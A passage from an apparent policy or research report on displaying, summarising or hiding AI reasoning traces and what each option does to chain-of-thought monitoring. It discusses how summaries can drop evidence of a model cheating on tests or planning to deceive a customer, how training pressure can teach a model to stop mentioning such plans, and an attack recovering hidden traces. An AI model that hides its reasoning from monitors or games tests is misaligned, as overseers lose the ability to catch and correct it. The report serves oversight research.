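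Summaries will probably lose some of the statements that a monitor looks for. In a 3,000-word trace about fixing a program, a summariser may leave out a remark such as "I'll skip the failing test" as a minor detail. Content rules can remove others. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises companies that run its open-weight models to show users only a summary. OpenAI does this in its own products, where the summariser also blocks harmful content. If a model plans to deceive a customer, a summariser like this could block the sentence describing the plan because it is harmful, even though the customer may need to read that sentence more than any other.

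Summaries can also make reasoning look better than it was. Kambhampati compares them to a teacher's explanation of a new problem that took many false starts to solve. The teacher presents the solution in whatever way helps students understand it, but an auditor who wants to know how the model reached its answer needs to see the false starts.

A developer could measure the loss with the tests it already uses for monitorability:

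1. Run the tests and keep both the raw trace and the summary of each attempt.
2. Give the same monitor the raw traces, then the summaries.
3. Compare the two g-mean² scores.
4. Check a sample of summaries for claims that have no basis in the trace.

Suppose the monitor catches 80% of cheats from the raw traces and correctly clears 95% of honest attempts, for a score of 0.76. If the summariser keeps the evidence in only half of the cases the monitor would have caught, and nothing else changes, the monitor catches 40% of cheats and the score falls to 0.38. Publishing both scores would let customers judge how far they can rely on summaries, without revealing the reasoning that competitors want to copy.

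Outside researchers can run a version of this test on open-weight models, whose raw traces are available. They could have several models summarise gpt-oss traces under typical instructions and measure what the summaries leave out. This would show how much summarising tends to lose, though a company's own summariser might lose less or more.

The question matters most to businesses that run agents built on a closed model. If they want to monitor those agents themselves, they can give their monitor only the actions, the answers and a summary. Until someone measures the loss for the summariser they depend on, they should rely mostly on the actions and treat a clean summary as very weak evidence of good behaviour.

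### Pressures that hiding leaves in place

Hiding the trace from customers doesn't hide it from graders. Customers didn't see the raw traces of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking or Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but graders accidentally had access to some of both models' traces during training. One program keeps the trace off the customer's screen and a separate one assembles the grader's input, so a developer has to check both.

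Spillover also continues as before, because it requires only a reward on the final answer. If anything, hiding the trace gives the company more reason to train the answer carefully, since customers have nothing else to judge.

Summarising or hiding traces may make length penalties more attractive. All three companies charge for the full trace even when the customer receives a summary or nothing. A customer who sees only a bill for 10,000 hidden tokens can't judge whether the checking in the trace was worth the money, and will probably prefer a model that uses fewer. Waiting is also more tedious with nothing to read. Anthropic lets programmers skip the summary so that the answer starts to appear sooner, but the model still has to finish thinking first.

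Hiding traces also does not prevent a developer from choosing example traces that look neat, or from repairing only the loopholes that a monitor finds. If the developer shows raw traces, an outsider might notice that a new model has stopped mentioning hints or admitting guesses. Hiding them therefore reduces the pressure from customers but removes an independent check on the other pressures.

A hidden trace may not stay hidden. Willison (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, reports that in August 2026 researchers showed they could recover hidden traces returned by the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though the attacks stopped working after the researchers told the companies. A company should therefore decide in advance how it will respond if an embarrassing trace gets out, even if it never intends to publish one.

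### Comparing the ways to display a trace

The table compares four options by their effect on pressure from readers. None of them affects grader exposure, spillover or length penalties directly.

| Option | Pressure it removes | Pressure it leaves or adds | Who loses sight of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace for everyone | None | Complaints, ratings and bad publicity about the trace itself | Nobody loses anything, apart from passages withheld as harmful |
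| Summary for everyone | Most of the reason to tidy the raw trace | Ratings that react to whatever the summary repeats | Customers and researchers lose the exact wording and anything the summariser omits |
| Nothing shown | Customers' reactions to the trace | Impatience with long waits and unexplained bills | Everyone outside the company loses everything except, usually, the length |
| Raw trace for vetted evaluators or customers, with a summary or nothing for others | Most public reactions to the trace | A wish to look good to the people with access | The public loses the raw trace and has to trust those who can read it |

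Hiding the trace completely protects it from pressure slightly better than showing a summary does. The advantage is small if the company already keeps ratings out of the reasoning model's reward, and hiding the trace also removes the clues a summary gives to someone debugging a prompt. Showing the raw trace is best for outside scrutiny, but whether this puts pressure on the trace depends on whether the company trains on complaints.

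*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* argues for graduated access. Businesses that use AI in critical work would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators could audit how high-risk systems reach decisions. Anthropic's Developer Mode was a limited version of this for customers. OpenAI gives anyone access to the raw traces of its gpt-oss models, though most of its customers use other models.

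An AI company can share hidden traces with evaluators more easily than with businesses. A business would want traces from its daily work, possibly millions of them, and a competitor could use those for distillation if they leaked. An evaluator can learn a lot from a small sample. For example, if a monitor catches about 80% of cheats, roughly 250 traces of known cheating are enough to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. The evaluator could read them on the AI company's computers, under a contract that forbids training on them.

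However, giving vetted evaluators access to the raw traces also puts pressure on those traces. Suppose an evaluator reports that 3% of traces discuss misleading the user. The company could make the model more honest or train it to stop discussing the subject. Either would reduce the figure to zero in the next report. The evaluator should therefore also run tests whose results prove what the model did, and ask for samples of what the graders receive. Because it can see the raw traces, it could also publish how much the company's summaries leave out.

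If a company won't publish raw traces, giving the public summaries and evaluators raw access seems better than doing only one of these. Independent developers still couldn't use raw traces to debug, so the company could give each of them a small monthly allowance, perhaps 200 raw traces from their own failed requests. That would cover a lot of debugging while giving competitors much less to copy than unlimited access would.
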